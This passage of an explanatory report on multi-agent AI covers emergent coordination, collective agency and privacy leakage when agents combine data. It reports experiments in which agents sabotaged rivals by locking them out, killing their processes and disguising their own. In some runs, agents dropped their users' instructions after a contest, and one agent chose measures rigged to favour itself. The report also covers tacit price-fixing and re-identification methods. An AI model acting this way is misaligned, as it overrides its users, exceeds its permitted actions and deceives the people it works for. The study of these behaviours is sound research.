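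Neither agreement would prevent what happened in the experiments, because Calvano's programs and the Anthropic agents that had no private channel relied on published prices, which RealPage's software may still use.

### Trouble without a plan

Agents can also get in each other's way because they are alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and they ran into similar failures.

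When agents all make the same decision about a limited resource, they can stop a system from working. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system that could handle only so many. Agents without any way to coordinate wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. No agent was trying to block the others. But if everyone else asks constantly, an agent that asks once a minute gets nothing, so each has a reason to ask constantly too, even though this ruins the system for all of them. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says that whether this works depends on the model and its instructions.

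In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model shared a computer, and each was given an ordinary instruction to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. The tasks were incompatible, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other, although nobody had asked them to. They locked each other out, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own.

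Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, with all three agents agreeing to a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never settled. With Opus 4.8, most settled within two hours. Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce could still involve sabotage. In some runs, one agent had already won by force before it reversed what it had done and negotiated. As agents become more capable, this kind of conflict can get worse before it gets better, because a more capable agent can lock out its rivals faster.

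Many truces ended with the agents cleaning up and asking a human to decide, as their users would presumably have wanted. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict peacefully in a way nobody had asked for. They held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. One agent tried to choose measures that looked neutral but would favour its own language.

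### Telling the causes apart

All of these groups developed some pattern of behaviour that no user had requested, but for different reasons. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what change would make the pattern go away.

| Cause | What should stop it | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Different models, or different information for each agent | 18 agents choosing one branch name |
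| Common incentives | Different rewards, or a limit on each agent | 2.4 million job requests |
| Imitation | Hiding what the others chose | Following a majority between meaningless options |
| Real coordination | Cutting off communication, or changing partners | Minimum prices agreed in private |

Shared training also makes language models err together when they vote. It can have this effect without any contact between agents, so monitoring their messages would not reveal it. Common incentives would probably still cause trouble in a mixed group, since any agent trying to get its job accepted would have a reason to flood the queue. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. That variety should reduce the problems caused by shared training much more than those caused by common incentives.

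Imitation is harder to separate from learning, because agents that move towards their neighbours' views may be copying them or may have heard a good argument, and the final vote looks the same. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. A model in which agents tend to give way to social pressure predicted their behaviour well. On mathematics questions, though, agents with the correct answer had the most influence, and discussion made groups more accurate. On political statements, with no correct answer to guide them, groups often drifted towards the political right.

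Several causes can also act together. The sabotage began with incompatible instructions, but the models ended it so differently that their training must matter too. Anthropic's price-matching could come from any of the four causes, since the agents ran on similar models, all sought profit, could see each other's prices and may have inferred that no seller gained from undercutting. Researchers could test these explanations by mixing in other companies' models, hiding the board, or having one seller cut its price and watching how the rest respond. The answer would matter in court because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, competition law usually targets explicit agreements, so sellers who reach the same high price without one may not have broken the law.

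## When does a group count as an agent with goals of its own?

A group of pricing programs that keeps prices high appears to have that as a goal, even if each program only follows a rule for increasing its own profit. Describing the group this way may be misleading because the behaviour has a simpler explanation, or it may be the best available way to predict what the group will do next.

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, illustrated the first possibility in *The Psychology of Thinking* with an ant crossing a beach. The ant angles up a steep dune, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and someone who didn't know what had made it might guess that it was left by an expert skier or a boat sailing upwind. But the ant has only a rough sense of where home is, and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it.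 Simon concluded that the path's complexity comes from the surface of the beach. On flat sand, the ant would walk more or less straight home.

People can easily make the same mistake about groups. The owner of a job queue might take 2.4 million requests from AI agents for a coordinated attack. A bigger queue would probably have ended the flood, whereas real attackers would have looked for another way to cause trouble.

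### Prediction as the test of a goal

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out when it is justified to ascribe goals to something. In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, one assumes that the thing is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for people and chess programs, and a little even for thermostats. Dennett excludes a lectern because everyone already knows that it will stay put, so saying that it wants to stay there adds no predictive power. For the same reason, it is pointless to say that army ants "want" to march in a circle.

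Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett argues that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss something if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares. A goal is a pattern of this kind, in which the means can vary while the end stays the same. In a group, the members are among the means. If one agent drops out and another takes over its part, we could have predicted this from the group's goal but not from a description of each agent's habits.

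### Groups that hold their own views

In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above the people in them. A review of the book gives their three criteria for an agent: it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it needs things to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List later defended the claim that groups can be agents as a realist one, because he thinks we cannot make sense of what such bodies do without treating them as goal-directed.

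*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) argues that a group's views need not be a tally of its members' views, using a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three agents vote on whether to release a program, and all accept that they should release it if it works and is secure.

| | Does it work? | Is it secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
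| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each agent's own answers are consistent. The group could avoid the contradiction by letting its first two answers determine the third, but it would then release a program that two of its three members would have held back. Pettit argues that any group with declared purposes will run into this problem and will have to make sure its views as a whole are rational. The group's decision can then differ from what most of its members would have decided.

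Agent B can manipulate this solution to get the outcome it wants by falsely reporting that the program doesn't work. The group would then hold a belief that two of its three members reject, which would make the group a rather poor agent.

A well-run company is an agent by List and Pettit's criteria, but a crowd at a bus stop is not. Termites are harder to classify, because a half-built mound guides the next termite but doesn't obviously represent anything. A group of AI agents might qualify more easily, since the agents can record what they have found out in one shared file and what the group is trying to do in another.

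### A causal test

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn Dennett's approach into a mathematical test based only on behaviour. The test starts with a causal model of what each member sees and does, what happens as a result, and how each member's strategy would change if the environment or another member's strategy changed.

The next step is a simpler model, in which a single agent stands in for the group. A translation links the two models, matching the members' actions to the single agent's actions, and changes in the members' circumstances to changes in its circumstances. One can then predict the effect of a change in two ways: make the change in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and make it in the simple model. The simple model passes if both give the same answer:

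$$P\bigl(\tau(V) \mid y\bigr) = P^*\bigl(V^* \mid \omega(y)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the change, and $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables in the detailed and simple models. $\tau$ translates outcomes and $\omega$ translates changes. The equation must hold for every change that $\omega$ covers, and when nothing changes.

The group is a collective agent if the single agent in the simple model always chooses the strategy that best serves some goal. Anything, even a lectern, would meet this test if every outcome served the goal equally well, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances.

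The double-bridge experiment, which gives ants a short and a long branch to food, shows why it matters to change a group's conditions instead of only observing it. A colony of Argentine ants seems to want the shorter path, but if experimenters open the short branch late, the colony keeps using the long one. Black garden ants do switch, so assuming that they want the shorter path predicts their behavior better.

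### A goal that neither part has

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train programs by reward. The critic's only aim is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction, and its only aim is for that prediction to be high. Neither aims to get the reward itself.

Suppose the actor can press one of two buttons. The left button leads to a green room 20% of the time and the right button 80% of the time. Otherwise they lead to a red room. The green room gives a reward 90% of the time and the red room 10% of the time. An accurate critic predicts a reward with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ for the left button and 0.74 for the right one, so the actor presses the right one. If someone swaps the rewards of the two rooms, the critic's predictions swap too, and the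 actor switches to the left button.

A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices as the actor and critic together. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this holds for every combination of probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent with a goal that neither part has. They assume that the critic already predicts as well as possible. Their model doesn't describe learning, and a critic that is still learning could lead the actor to a bad choice.

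The result matters for safety because someone who checked the actor and the critic separately would miss the incentive that best explains what the pair does. Under a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram, neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence which room they end up in, but the single agent does.

Conversely, agents that share a goal don't always form a collective agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for both. The two agents would also do this if each assumed the other would adapt to its choice. This may be much easier for agents that can discuss their plans, so letting agents with a shared goal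 communicate could turn them into a collective agent.

### Countries as agents

To try the method on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out how the votes would change. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into a single set of preferences for each country. Finally, they tested on 500 new cases how well they could predict pollution by treating each country as a single agent with those preferences.

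| Voting method | Prediction error | Error if one assumes no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the first method, payments remove any reason to lie about one's preferences, and the country chooses whatever gives its citizens the greatest total benefit. This makes the country a single agent by construction, so the 95% mainly shows that the training worked. The median-vote result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a single-agent model would predict the vote well. With a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for everyone, so the country's goal changes with every draw even though each dictator's own goal is stable. The poor score shows only that training didn't find a useful single-agent model, not that none would work.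 The citizens' preferences also all had the same mathematical form, which made them easier to summarise than those of a real electorate.

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member's strategy is fixed and the simple model keeps all the detail about what the group sees when it acts. A member with a fixed strategy may react to what it sees, but the way it reacts never changes, even if its actions start to have different consequences. To be a non-trivial agent, the group would have to change its strategy when a different one served its goal better, but its members can't change theirs.

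This condition may be easy to check for a simple robot, but it is ambiguous for an AI agent. A trained language model is a fixed rule for turning text into text, yet an agent that reads that its usual method has stopped working may try another one. Whether this counts as a new strategy or as the old one reacting to new text depends on how the researcher models the agent. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proof as a first step and have so far only proposed applying their framework to groups of language models. One proposal concerns safety methods in which two AI systems debate and a judge relies on them being opponents. The framework might help rule out cooperation between the debaters.

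### Measuring coordination by information

A causal model requires a lot of knowledge about how each member would respond to changes. Measures based on information can start from a record of what the members did. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveal about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

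$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Redundant} + \text{Unique}_1 + \text{Unique}_2 + \text{Synergistic}$$

Information from two sources is redundant if either source provides it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Two accurate thermometers in the same room are redundant, because the second adds nothing to the first. The two switches that control a staircase light provide synergistic information, because you can work out whether the light is on by looking at both, while looking at only one gives you no clue. Riedl and Rosas count a group's behaviour as emergent only if the members carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

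*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses, only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total overshoots in one direction and then the other, so it helps if some agents adjust more than others.

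Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, including details such as an occupation and a personality. The third included personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. There were signs of synergy with all three prompts, but agents differed from each other more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently when they also had the instruction. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. Even then, they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, which suggests that the agents were mostly following a common pattern.

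The third prompt did not make groups significantly more successful. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both tended to do better, which suggests they may need different roles and a common direction. The evidence of synergy also depends on pooling hundreds of groups. In one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of groups had a result below the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. Riedl used a single task, and measured synergy mostly in pairs because the full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more sources.

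Strong synergy wouldn't show that a group has a goal, as the staircase light example shows. The measure can also miss groups that do have a goal. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information. A thousand copies of one agent, all trying to open the same file in the same way, might therefore show no synergy, even though treating them as one agent with the goal of opening it would make their behaviour easy to predict.

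### General ability from a network

A group might also become dangerous because of how much it can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to each other. In their example, a coordinator writing a financial report sends one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse trends, then combines the results.

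Tomašev and colleagues' argument is largely economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use many cheaper specialists, and common communication standards will make these easy to connect. General ability could then build up gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator. Either way, it might go unnoticed, because no single system would have changed enough to fail a test. They therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can do and watching for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

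Tomašev and colleagues concede some difficulties. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. If people fill the gaps, the claim may become trivial, since people with good tools can already do everything people do. They reply that such a mixed group would still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and used people only for narrow tasks. They also say they are describing future networks, not present ones.

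Part of their case is already out of date. They pointed to gaps in what single models could do, noting that most could complete only software tasks that take under three hours. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If single agents keep improving at this rate, one may become general before any network does.

Researchers also disagree about whether a collection of specialists would be generally intelligent. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that millions of expert modules would amount to general intelligence even if no common principle united them, because human ability is also largely a collection of narrow skills. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists 23 constraints and argues that no single change of architecture could satisfy them all, which would apply to connecting agents as much as to enlarging one model.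 The difference matters in practice when a task fits none of the specialists. The network then has to divide the task in a new way, which groups have so far done much better for financial analysis than for Minecraft.

A network could also be general without being an agent. Tomašev and colleagues compare some groups to companies, which may have aims of their own, and others to financial markets, where abilities emerge from many separate decisions. A market can do things that no single trader can, but there may be no goal that predicts what it does.

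### Whether safety depends on the answer

A group can do serious harm without a goal of its own. For example, the person who split the harmful programming jobs between two models supplied the aim. So there is no reason to settle whether a group counts as an agent before limiting what it can reach.

Knowing whether a group has a goal helps predict how it will respond when someone gets in its way. Suppose a company's agents have been passing customer records to each other through a shared folder, and the company closes the folder. If the records spread only because every agent saved its work there, they will stop spreading. If the group behaves like an agent that wants the records, they will start to move by another route, such as email, and agents that weren't involved before may begin to help. The company would then have to protect the records themselves, because closing one route at a time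 wouldn't be enough.

Investigators can turn this into a test by blocking one route to a result and seeing whether the group reaches it another way. But recovery alone doesn't show that the goal belongs to the group. TERMES robots can finish a building after one of them breaks down, but people gave them the goal. AI agents may also each be pursuing their own task and find the same detour separately because they share the same training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run the agents both alone and together, and see whether the group pursues something its members don't pursue alone. The OpenAI agents that cooperated in 2026 are the most obvious test case outside a planned experiment.

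## How can a group learn a secret that none of its members holds?

A group can uncover sensitive data, whether or not it has a goal of its own, if its members or an observer combine what each member knows. In the purest case, no member knows anything about the secret beforehand.

Suppose the secret $S$ is a single bit, either 0 or 1. One agent holds a random bit $A$, another holds a random bit $B$, and $S$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

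| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, so an agent that sees $A = 0$ can only guess whether $S$ is 0 or 1, and so can the agent that sees $B$. If the two compare their bits, they know the secret, just as someone who sees both switches of a staircase light can tell whether it is on.

Mutual information puts a number on this, as the average reduction in uncertainty. A fair coin toss counts as one bit of uncertainty. Here

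$$I(S;A) = 0, \qquad I(S;B) = 0, \qquad I(S;A,B) = 1$$

The same thing can happen with any number of agents. If 100 agents each hold a random bit and the secret is whether the number of 1s is odd, all 100 together can work it out, but any 99 of them know nothing about it. Cryptographers use this method to split a key among several people so that nobody can use it alone. A rule that limits what each agent may know about a secret therefore can't guarantee that the group won't learn it, even if the limit is zero.

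### Three harmless tables

Real records rarely divide so neatly, but ordinary business data can have a similar effect. Imagine a pharmacy chain with three AI agents. The first manages accounts:

| Customer number | Name |
|---|---|
| 4417 | Maria Lopez |
| 4418 | Tom Baker |
| 4419 | Li Chen |

The second handles orders and has no access to names:

| Customer number | Purchase |
|---|---|
| 4417 | Blood glucose test strips |
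| 4418 | Sun cream |
| 4419 | Nicotine patches |

The third answers questions about products and has no access to customers at all:

| Product | Likely reason for buying it |
|---|---|
| Blood glucose test strips | Diabetes |
| Sun cream | None in particular |
| Nicotine patches | Giving up smoking |

Joining two tables means matching the rows that have a value in common. Matching on customer number links Maria Lopez to the test strips, and matching on product links the strips to diabetes. The group can tell that she probably has diabetes, although no table contains both a name and a medical condition. The conclusion might be wrong, since she could be buying the strips for her father, but an insurer that acted on it could harm her either way.

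Shutting down the product agent would hardly help, because any capable language model already knows what test strips are for. Breaking the link between the other two tables would be more useful, for example by giving each agent a different set of customer numbers. But if both tables also record dates of birth and postcodes, the agents may still be able to use those to match people.

### Identifying people without their names

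Database researchers worried about such problems long before there were AI agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that several statistics from one database can together expose an individual's record even if each is permitted. Suppose a payroll system refuses to give totals for fewer than ten people. One agent asks for the total pay of an 11-person department and gets $715,000. Another asks for the total for its ten members who joined before this year and gets $640,000. Together, the two totals reveal that the newest employee earns $75,000, even though neither agent broke the rule.

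*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) is the best-known work on identifying people from partial records. At the time, 44 American states had laws requiring hospital data to be collected, and the data often included each patient's ZIP code (the American postcode), date of birth and sex, but not their name. Latanya Sweeney paid 20 dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which contained the same three details plus names and addresses. Anyone with both datasets could match them and attach names to diagnoses.

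Such matching works best when few people have the same combination of details. Sweeney counted 365,000 possible combinations of birth date, sex and ZIP code in Cambridge, for only 54,805 voters. From 1990 census data, she estimated that the combination was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. With the town or city in place of the ZIP code, the figure was 53%.

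In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Philippe Golle (2006) estimated lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, which still mean that three ordinary details identify most Americans. He couldn't explain the difference because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. He suspected that part of it came from the 1990 census, whose ZIP code data were based on a sample and grouped ages into five-year bands. Golle also had to estimate birthdays by assuming that births are spread evenly over the year.

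His results also suggest a remedy. If the records give only the year of birth instead of the full date, the share of people they identify falls from 63% to 0.2%. Many anonymisation methods blur details this way, but they can still fail when more than one organisation publishes data about the same people.

### Two anonymous lists and one patient

A common standard for blurred data is k-anonymity, which requires every record to look the same as at least $k-1$ others in details such as age and postcode. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, describe two imaginary hospitals that each publish data meeting this standard. Alice is 28 and has been to both. Her employer knows this, as well as her postcode, and looks for records that could be hers:

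| Hospital | Matching records | Conditions listed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (twice) |
| Second | 6 | AIDS, tuberculosis (twice), flu, cancer (twice) |

AIDS is the only condition on both lists, so the employer concludes that Alice has it. Each hospital hid her among several other patients, but the employer can still work out her condition by combining the lists, even if neither hospital knew that the other had published anything.

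Ganta and colleagues tested this attack on two census databases, with occupation as the secret. They drew two samples from each database, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised each sample separately. With $k = 5$, comparing the two samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other. The attack narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for more than 60% of people in the first database and about 95% in the second.

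Larger groups gave better protection. The tests also favoured the attacker, who was assumed to know which people were in both samples and how to find each person's group. With one anonymising method, a simple way of finding the group was right only about 70% of the time. Each person's occupation was also the same in both samples, whereas a patient may visit two hospitals for different reasons, and comparing the lists could then give a wrong answer. Even so, anonymising each release properly did not protect people who appeared in both.

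Intelligence agencies call this kind of reasoning the mosaic theory. David Pozen's 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal* examined how the American government had used it to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests. The abstract, reprinted in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, defines it as the idea that items of little or no use individually can become significant when combined. Federal agencies relied on it more aggressively after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Pozen considers the theory essentially valid, but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that are impossible to disprove and open to abuse, and that judges should examine such claims more closely.

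His criticism also applies to AI agents. Almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others, so an organisation that withheld every such fact would have to withhold nearly all its data. It would do better with a way to measure how much each answer adds to what someone could already work out.

### How privacy losses add up

Differential privacy provides such a measure. Instead of hiding people in groups, a differentially private system adds randomness to its answers, so that no answer depends much on any one person's record. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two databases that differ only in one person's data, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the method that produces the answer, and let $T$ be any set of possible answers. The method satisfies differential privacy with limit $\varepsilon$ if, for every such pair of databases and every such set,

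$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_1) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_2) \in T]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, changing one person's record can make any given answer at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely. Seeing the answer can therefore change someone's odds on what the record contains by at most that factor.

If a system gives several answers, each with its own independent randomness, the factors multiply, so the limits add. Ten answers with a limit of 0.5 each have a total limit of 5, which allows a combined factor of up to $e^5$, or about 148. The table shows how much this could change the estimate of someone who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that Maria has diabetes.

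| Answers, each with a limit of 0.5 | Total limit | Largest change in the odds | Highest chance after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 times | 11% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 22,000 times | 99.6% |

The total is the same whether one agent receives all ten answers or ten agents receive one each. In the second case, each agent stays within a limit of 0.5, but if the agents share their answers, the group's limit is 5. Lahjouji and Colaco say that a system needs to add up the losses over a whole session instead of considering each query separately. They call doing this for AI agents an open problem.

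These figures are upper limits, and real answers often reveal much less. K-anonymity provides no such limit. Ganta and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, including data that other organisations have anonymised by other methods. Neither hospital in their example could have promised Alice anything similar, because her privacy depended on what the other hospital published.

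However, differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. A study might find that most people who buy glucose test strips have diabetes. Anyone who knew that Maria had bought the strips could then guess that she has diabetes, even if she wasn't in the study. Differential privacy limits only what the study reveals through Maria's own record, so it would do nothing about the pharmacy's third table.

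### Averaging away the noise

A majority vote can be more accurate than its members because independent errors tend to cancel out. The random noise that protects private data is also a kind of independent error, and a group can remove it in the same way. If each answer has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent answers has noise with standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

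One hundred answers therefore reduce the noise to a tenth.

Suppose a clinic's database gives an approximate count of its patients with diabetes. An attacker knows that the true number is 43 if Maria has it and 42 if she doesn't, and considers both equally likely. To protect such a count with a limit of 0.5, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the attacker sees one answer and picks whichever number is closer, they will be right about 61% of the time. But if 100 agents each ask the question and each answer has fresh noise, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.28, and the attacker will be right about 96% of the time.

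Adding up the limits for each answer would have shown that this was possible. One hundred answers at 0.5 each add up to 50, and $e^{50}$ is a 22-digit number, so the guarantee no longer rules out anything that matters. The total limit can, however, be far above what a particular attack achieves. With ten answers the total is 5, which would in principle allow an attacker to be right 99% of the time, but the simple average is right only about 70% of the time.

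The clinic could store its first noisy answer and give the same one to everybody who asks. The errors would then be perfectly correlated, so 100 copies would reveal no more than one. This correlation protects privacy, although it makes a vote less reliable. But the agents could get around the stored answer by asking slightly different questions, such as how many patients don't have diabetes and how many there are altogether. The system would have to recognise that together these amount to the same question, or count the privacy loss from each.

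### Agents that work in sequence

Groups of AI agents often work in sequence. One agent might read a request, a second look up records and a third write the reply, each using its own private information. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) studied how much private information the final reply can reveal when every agent stays within its own privacy limit.

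In their model, agent $i$ receives the previous agent's output, some public information and a secret $S_i$, and produces an output $O_i$. Each output may reveal at most $b_i$ bits about that agent's own secret, so $I(O_i;S_i) \le b_i$. Asif and Amiri proved that what the last of $N$ agents puts out can then reveal, about all the secrets together, no more than

$$2^{N-1} b_1 + 2^{N-2} b_2 + \cdots + 2\,b_{N-1} + b_N$$

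In the bound, each agent's limit counts twice as much as the next agent's. If every agent has the same limit $b$, the bound is $(2^N-1)\,b$. Asif and Amiri interpret this as leakage growing along the chain, and conclude that the early agents need the strictest controls.

But the bound is a ceiling, and a much lower one follows from the same assumptions. What agent $i$'s output reveals about all the secrets so far has two parts. One is what it reveals about the agent's own secret, which is at most $b_i$. The other is what it reveals about the earlier secrets to someone who already knows $S_i$. That information can only have come through the previous agent's output, so there can't be more of it than that output contained:

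$$I(O_i;S_1,\dots,S_i) \le b_i + I(O_{i-1};S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

Each agent therefore adds at most its own limit, and the whole chain can reveal at most $b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_N$. For agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, the two ceilings are far apart:

| Agents in the chain | Asif and Amiri's ceiling | Sum of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 5 | 3.1 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 102.3 bits | 1 bit |

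A chain can reach the sum of its agents' limits, for instance if each agent copies everything it receives and adds 0.1 bits about its own secret. So Asif and Amiri are right that a limit on each agent does not limit the group by the same amount, because ten agents can reveal ten times as much as any one of them may. But the total doesn't double with each agent, and the theory gives no reason to control the early agents more strictly than the late ones. Asif and Amiri do report experimental support for controlling the early agents first, from tests in which they protected only some of the agents, and this may hold for the chains they tested. Their main experiments measured the average leakage per agent, not the total from the chain.

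The assumptions may matter more in practice than the size of the bound. Asif and Amiri assume that the secrets are independent, that each agent sees only the previous output and its own information, and that the attacker sees only the final output. To see why the last assumption matters, suppose the first agent sends a random bit unrelated to any secret, and the second replies with the exclusive-or of that bit and its own one-bit secret. Neither message reveals anything by itself, so both agents meet a leakage limit of zero and the final output is safe. But anyone who reads both messages can work out the secret. A group that works through a shared forum or keeps a log of its messages lets readers combine them in this way.

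Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even when a serious leak is possible. An agent that fully reveals a one-bit secret in one case out of 1,000, and reveals nothing in the others, leaks only 0.001 bits on average. Differential privacy with a small limit would not allow this, because its limit applies to every possible answer.

### The case against checking agents one at a time

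Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a paper from the company Kamiwaza AI, argues that existing access control systems treat each request as a separate decision. As a result, Tallam says, they can't determine whether someone who is allowed to use each of several sources is also allowed to have the result of combining them. This problem existed before AI, but Tallam gives three reasons why agents make it harder. They may find new sources while they work, so nobody can list the sources in advance. A neural network combines the results, and nobody has specified exactly what it will do. The person who receives the answer may not know where it came from.

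An example using exclusive-or shows that this is more than a gap in current software. Suppose one agent receives a random bit, and a second agent receives either another random bit or the exclusive-or of the first bit and a patient's test result. Each agent's bit looks like a coin toss on its own, so any test that examines the agents one at a time will have the same chance of each outcome in both cases. But if the second agent received the exclusive-or, the pair can combine their bits to recover the test result. An inspector can tell the cases apart only by looking at both agents' data together.

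Real secrets seldom divide so perfectly. A purchase record reveals something about health even without a name, so someone checking the orders agent alone might notice that its data are risky. Such checks are worth having, because the group can't combine details that its agents never receive. But an inspector who rejected every record with some possible connection to a person's health would make the mistake that Pozen describes, and the pharmacy couldn't operate.

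Checking combinations instead of agents quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty tables can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. Many of these will be harmless, and whether the others are a problem depends on who receives the result. Maria's doctor may well be entitled to know both her name and what she buys, while a marketing department is not. Tallam suggests setting rules about which combinations each person may receive and recording the sources used for every answer, but considers the general problem unsolved.

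Many groups of agents are bad at sharing their pieces and recognising how they fit together, but this is a weakness of particular models, not reliable protection. In Anthropic's experiment with split facts, groups of Mythos 5 agents usually chose correctly where other models failed. Even now, this weakness may not protect much, because someone outside the group can combine the pieces, as Alice's employer did when it learned her diagnosis from two hospitals that had never exchanged a message.

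## How much sensitive data do groups of AI agents leak?

How much sensitive data groups of AI agents leak depends heavily on what counts as a leak. In a healthcare example from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a scheduling agent produced an appointment confirmation that contained no private information beyond what the appointment required. But to arrange the appointment, it had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

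Studies often use the word "leak" for three different events. The first is oversharing, in which an agent receives data it doesn't need, such as a patient's record passed on by another agent. This breaks the rule of data minimisation, under which each agent receives only the data its task requires. The second is leakage in the stricter sense, in which data leaves the system and reaches someone with no right to it, perhaps because the agent that received the record includes it in a request to another company's software. The third is the resulting harm to a person, such as an insurer refusing to cover the patient.

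Oversharing makes leakage more likely, because each extra copy of the data could end up in a log or with an agent that an attacker controls. It may also be illegal in itself, since European and Quebec law require organisations to use no more personal data than necessary. But overshared data may never leave the company, and El Yagoubi and colleagues don't claim that every case they counted was a breach.

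### Messages between agents

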